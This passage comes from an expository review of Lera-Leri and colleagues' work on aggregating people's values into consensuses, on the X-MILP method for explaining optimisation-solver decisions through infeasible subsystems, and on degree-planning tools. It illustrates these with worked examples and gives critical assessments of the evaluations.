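Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues prefer the median limit for the residents because the tightest limit produces one large group and leaves many people on their own. With eight groups, becoming an energy supplier is the top option in one group and the bottom option in another.

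The countries split into a mostly Western group and a mostly Eastern one that includes Italy and Portugal. Religious people judge same-sex parenthood at −0.62 in one group and 0.11 in the other. The text assigns the favourable judgements to the more religious group, but the country data suggest that the labels are swapped. Lera-Leri's single consensus at p = 2 with equal weights is −0.224. Only Slovenia, Hungary and Italy are within 0.1 of that, so the complaint that one consensus can misrepresent nearly everyone seems right here.

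The paper reports a "substantial improvement in individual utilities" over Lera-Leri's method. For the matrices, the p = ∞ consensus gave residents utilities from −12.33 to −8, where 0 is perfect agreement. The p = 1 consensus gave the widest spread, with very low utilities for some residents. More residents had high utilities under the new method, and tightening the limits increased that number.

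This comparison favours the new method in two ways. First, Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues define utility as minus the squared distance from a person's own views, with extra weight on the values that person cares about most. The best agreement for a group under that definition is a weighted mean, which is close to Lera-Leri's method at p = 2, but they compared their results only with p = 1 and p = ∞. Second, splitting people into more groups improves the fit almost automatically, and with one group per person it would be perfect. There is still a good case for several agreements, but the size of the improvement is weak evidence for it.

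The case for decentralisation is weaker. One stated advantage is privacy, because agents would share data only with their neighbours. The experiments didn't test this advantage, because every agent could reach every other agent at each step.

Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2025) deal with the number of groups more directly in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences*. Their algorithm uses people's choices between pairs of options to look for one shared meaning for each value and a separate set of priorities for each cluster of people. They apply it to data on train journeys and score the result on representativeness (how well each cluster's priorities match its members' choices) and conciseness (how much the two most similar clusters differ). Adding clusters can improve representativeness but tends to worsen conciseness.

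Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues object that aggregation methods require people to score every possible decision against every value. This is a little unfair to the Dutch study, in which residents gave points and reasons and the researchers worked out the rest. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues' own method assumes that people agree on what each value means, so it would not fit the two mourners who disagree about wearing black.

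Lera-Leri and his co-authors had already raised the demand for several agreements themselves, which is a good reply to it. In a 2023 paper on value inference, he, Liscio and others warned that people may cluster around different consensuses. In the 2024 paper, Lera-Leri and his co-authors proposed finding communities with similar value systems, computing a consensus for each, and then combining the communities. The existing regression could compute each community's consensus unchanged.

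The final step matters because some decisions can't be split. Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues suggest that a municipality could adopt different policies in different areas, but this works only if people who agree live near one another. If the town needs a single energy policy, someone still has to combine the eight agreements into one, which means choosing a p and deciding whether a small community counts as much as a large one.

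The other planned extension, which dates from 2022, is to let each person choose their own p. This would take the choice away from the policymaker, but many people would probably choose the p that gave their own views the most influence rather than the one they thought fair. Neither the 2022 nor the 2024 paper includes a way to prevent this.

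## Explaining the decisions of optimisation software

Optimisation software can find the best plan without explaining why anyone should accept it. Before following a recommendation, a student may want to know why a degree plan leaves out a popular course, or a manager why a schedule puts an urgent job last. In his thesis abstract for the IIIA-CSIC programme, Lera-Leri proposes to build systems that recommend optimal solutions to real-world problems, and a general framework for explaining those recommendations. He plans to formulate the problems so that commercial solvers can handle them, and to evaluate the systems on real data.

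### A small planning problem

His explanation method works on mixed-integer linear programs (MILPs). In a MILP the objective and the constraints are linear, and some of the variables must be whole numbers. The general form is

$$\text{minimise}\quad c^{T}x+h^{T}y\qquad\text{subject to}\quad Ax+Gy\le b$$

Here $x$ contains the whole-number variables and $y$ those that can take any value. The lists $c$ and $h$ give the amount each unit of a variable adds to the objective, and matching rows of $A$, $G$ and $b$ together form one constraint. Whole numbers are useful for yes-or-no decisions, since a student can't take 0.7 of a course.

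Suppose a student has 10 hours a week to prepare for a job. Each course teaches some of the skills the job requires, with no overlap between courses.

| Course | Hours | Required skills taught |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Statistics (compulsory) | 6 | 1 |
| Databases | 5 | 4 |
| Programming | 4 | 3 |
| Design | 3 | 2 |

Let $x_1$ to $x_4$ represent the courses in the order of the table, each equal to 1 if the course is in the plan and 0 otherwise. The planner maximises $x_1+4x_2+3x_3+2x_4$, subject to $x_1=1$ and $6x_1+5x_2+4x_3+3x_4\le 10$. (Maximising a number is the same as minimising its negative.) The best plan is Statistics and Programming, which takes exactly 10 hours and teaches four skills.

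The student may well ask why the plan leaves out Databases, which teaches four skills by itself. An answer to why a system chose one thing rather than another is called a contrastive explanation.

### From a question to a conflict

In July 2025, Lera-Leri and colleagues published X-MILP (Explainable MILP), a method for building such explanations. It begins by turning the user's question into one or more extra constraints. "Why not Databases?" becomes $x_2=1$, which forces the course into the plan, and "Why Programming?" becomes $x_3=0$, which keeps it out. A question about why one course was chosen over another needs both kinds of constraint.

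X-MILP then combines the new constraint with all the original ones and adds a "minimality constraint", which requires the new plan to be at least as good as the old one (for the student, at least four skills). If the student's request doesn't allow an equally good plan, these constraints can't all hold, and the explanation consists of the ones that conflict.

To find conflicting constraints, the solver looks for an irreducible infeasible subsystem (IIS), a set of constraints that cannot all be satisfied together but can be if any one of them is removed. One method, the deletion filter, removes constraints one at a time. It leaves a constraint out if the rest still conflict, because that constraint is not needed to produce the conflict, and puts it back otherwise.

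In the student's case, removing the four-skill minimum doesn't end the conflict, so it is left out of the explanation. Removing any one of the request, the compulsory course or the time limit does, so all three are kept. The explanation is that Databases and Statistics together take 11 hours and the student has 10. From this, the student can see that they could drop the request, get an exemption from Statistics or find another hour.

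### Requests that are possible but worse

By contrast, the student could take Design with Statistics in nine hours. That would leave no time for Programming, so the plan would teach three skills instead of four. The request is feasible until X-MILP adds the minimality constraint. The IIS then has four members: the request for Design, the compulsory course, the time limit and the four-skill minimum.

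Earlier methods usually solve the whole problem again with the request included and compare the two solutions. Georgara, Rodríguez-Aguilar and Carles Sierra had done this for team formation, reporting how much worse the user's preferred team would be. Lera-Leri and colleagues prefer to give reasons and avoid numerical comparisons, citing a 2019 review by Tim Miller of social science research on how people explain things. The disadvantage is that the student never learns how much would be lost by granting the request. Someone who knew that taking Design would mean one fewer skill but save an hour a week might happily accept the plan that the software rates as worse.

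The minimality constraint is also hard to put into words. X-MILP uses sentence templates to translate constraints into reasons. Its three templates for scheduling problems cover tasks that must be completed, tasks that must come before others, and scarce resources. None covers the minimality constraint, although any explanation of a feasible but worse request has to include it.

If the user's request leads to an equally good plan, all the constraints can hold together and there is no IIS. In that case, the correct answer is that the solver could just as well have chosen what the user wanted.

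A problem can also have many IISs, and their number can grow exponentially with the number of constraints. X-MILP gives a sufficient set of reasons, which may not be all of them. If Databases also clashed with Statistics in the timetable, either the clash or the shortage of hours would be enough to rule it out, and the solver might report only the clash. The student could then get the timetable changed and still be an hour short.

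### The graph of reasons

X-MILP turns the IIS, a list of formulas, into a diagram. Each constraint becomes a box, and a line joins two boxes if their constraints share a variable. In the Databases example, the time limit is in the middle, with lines to the request and the compulsory course. The templates then replace the formulas with sentences, producing a "graph of reasons".

Lera-Leri and colleagues prove that this graph is always connected. If it split into separate pieces, the pieces would share no variables. Each piece would be smaller than the full IIS, so its constraints could all hold together. The solutions for the pieces could then be combined into a solution for the whole IIS, which by definition has none. Every reason in the graph is therefore linked to the question, at least indirectly.

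The main example is a project with 30 activities and four resources, which takes at least 43 units of time. A user asks why activity 24 doesn't finish before time 41. The graph shows seven reasons. Activity 24 has to wait for 23, which waits for 22, which waits for both 16 and 17. Activities 16 and 17 must both be done, and they compete for resource 4 at time 23. A manager could learn from this that more of resource 4 might help, which would be hard to see from the schedule alone.

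The answer depends on the exact translation of the question. The paper gives two inconsistent translations of "why does this group of activities finish at time t?" The table of questions requires at least one activity in the group to finish at a time other than t, while the text requires all of them to do so. The second requirement is stricter and could fail for reasons that don't affect the first.

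X-MILP searches for an IIS and builds the graph in the same way for every MILP, but an expert has to write the question translations and sentence templates for each new kind of problem.

### Running times and explanation sizes

Lera-Leri and colleagues tested X-MILP on 1,440 standard scheduling problems with 30, 60 or 90 activities, and on 240 simulated auctions in which the seller picks the combination of bids that brings in the most money. They used eight types of question for each scheduling problem and auction, which gave 13,440 explanations, all from the commercial solver CPLEX.

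For scheduling problems, the median time was 31.2 seconds to find a solution and 3.3 seconds to explain it, and more than 75% of explanations took less than a minute. Questions about why an activity doesn't finish before a given time were the slowest to answer, and the researchers don't yet know why. This is a drawback, because that is probably what people most want to ask about a schedule.

Results for auctions were more mixed. With 20 or 50 bids, explanations took at most 0.02 seconds on average. With 100 or 200 bids, explanations for two of the four types of auction still took less than a second, but those for auctions of neighbouring regions took 550 seconds, about 20 times as long as finding the winning bids. The paper's conclusion that small and medium auctions take less than a minute is therefore too generous. With 500 or 1,000 bids, explanation became hard for almost every type. X-MILP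 has the advantage of not having to solve the optimisation problem again, but this saves no time when explaining the solution takes longer than finding it.

CPLEX doesn't guarantee the smallest IIS, so the researchers compared it with FORQES, an algorithm that does. Both produced sets of the same size in about 70% of cases, and the FORQES set was smaller by more than two constraints in only 7%. FORQES took about 40,000 times as long on average, so CPLEX was the more practical choice.

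These sizes are relative, and the paper doesn't give a typical number of reasons per explanation. The smallest IIS for a schedule with 90 activities could still be too big to read. According to Miller's review, people usually select one or two reasons when they explain something, and the 30-activity example has seven.

The researchers measured only computing time and the size of the IIS, and didn't ask anyone whether the explanations helped. They showed that X-MILP can produce explanations quickly for many problems, but their claim that users understand a graph better than a list is still a hypothesis. A simple test would be to give some users the graph, some the list and some a numerical comparison, then compare how well each group can say what would have to change for their request to succeed.

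### Planning a degree around a job

The degree planner is the most developed application in this part of his work. *Computing job-tailored degree plans towards the acquisition of professional skills* (Lera-Leri, Bistaffa and colleagues, 2025) describes how it chooses a student's university subjects so that the skills they teach match the requirements of one or more target jobs as closely as possible. The planner uses standard solvers and works in real time. Lera-Leri wrote the paper with Bistaffa, Rodríguez-Aguilar and Tomas Trescak of Western Sydney University, and the data came from that university's degree in information and communications technology. *Agent-assisted life-long education and learning* (Trescak, Lera-Leri and colleagues), an earlier paper by the same four, proposes software agents that put together personal education pathways.

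According to the slides from a July 2024 talk by Lera Leri (2024), *Experimentando con soluciones de aprendizaje personalizado*, the degree lasts six semesters and requires 240 credits. Each subject is worth 10 credits, so a student takes 24. Sixteen are compulsory, and the planner chooses the other eight, which must include whatever the student needs to complete a major. The planner must also respect prerequisites, the credit limit for each semester and the semesters in which the university offers each subject. The target jobs are 118 digital occupations from an Australian government agency, each with a list of skills, most of which have a required level. An intrusion detection specialist, for example, needs programming at level 3 and penetration testing at level 4.

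For 10% of the jobs, the planner found a degree plan that covered more than 90% of the skills, and for 58% it covered more than half. For the remaining jobs, about 50, even the best plan covered half the skills or fewer. Because the plans are optimal, choosing different subjects wouldn't close this gap, so if the skill data are accurate, the gap comes from what the university teaches. This supports the 2025 paper's suggestion that the planner could help degree designers as well as students. Lera Leri also found that students clearly benefit from planning from the start of the degree, and warned them against choosing many target jobs.

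The talk covered a simpler planner that recommends online courses to young people on a platform called Yoma. For someone who wants to become a web developer and has 40 hours a month for three months, it recommends courses in interface design, JavaScript and databases, one a month. Lera Leri reported a trial with 45 people, in which the test group scored 4.0 out of 5 and the control group 3.8. With so few people, a gap that small could easily be due to chance. The trial was about whether people would follow the recommendations and how much time they wanted to spend, so it gives no evidence about explanations either.

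The Spanish National Research Council (CSIC) is offering to license what appears to be the same technology. Its *Intelligent Training Path Planning for Professional Skills Development* describes a working prototype that chooses courses to maximise "job affinity", the match between what a person learns and what a job needs. The connection is likely but unconfirmed, because the document names no researchers.

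### Could X-MILP explain a value consensus?

Value aggregation, like degree planning, turns a human decision into an optimisation problem, and Lera-Leri and colleagues name both as future applications of X-MILP. But no known paper explains a value consensus to the people it covers.

X-MILP could mathematically be applied at p = 1 and p = ∞, because finding the consensus is then a linear program, which is a MILP without whole-number variables. At the values of p in between, the minimality constraint is not linear, so X-MILP would need a different kind of solver.

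The explanations would look very different at the two extremes of p. At p = ∞, the consensus of 34 European countries gives a value of 0.58 for preferring religiosity to permissiveness. If someone asks why it isn't 0.5 or lower, one IIS contains only that request, the largest gap that the optimal consensus allows (0.36) and Georgia's score of 0.94. These conflict because a consensus of 0.5 would be 0.44 away from Georgia's score. The explanation is short, but in a survey of residents, a similar one would reveal one person's answer.

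At p = 1, everyone's gap counts towards the total, so an explanation may have to mention almost everyone. For three people with scores of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9, the consensus is 0.3, and explaining why it isn't 0.4 requires all three scores. For the 795 residents in the Dutch energy consultation, a graph of reasons could have hundreds of boxes.

If someone asked, for example, why religious Europeans come out slightly in favour of divorce at p = ∞ rather than slightly against it, X-MILP would find no conflict to explain, because the two results tie. This would be a warning to policymakers not to read anything into the result.

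X-MILP couldn't explain the choice of p, because the decision-maker chooses it before the optimisation starts. A German who learned that Georgia's score had ruled out a lower number could reasonably ask why one country should have that much influence, and the decision-maker would have to answer.
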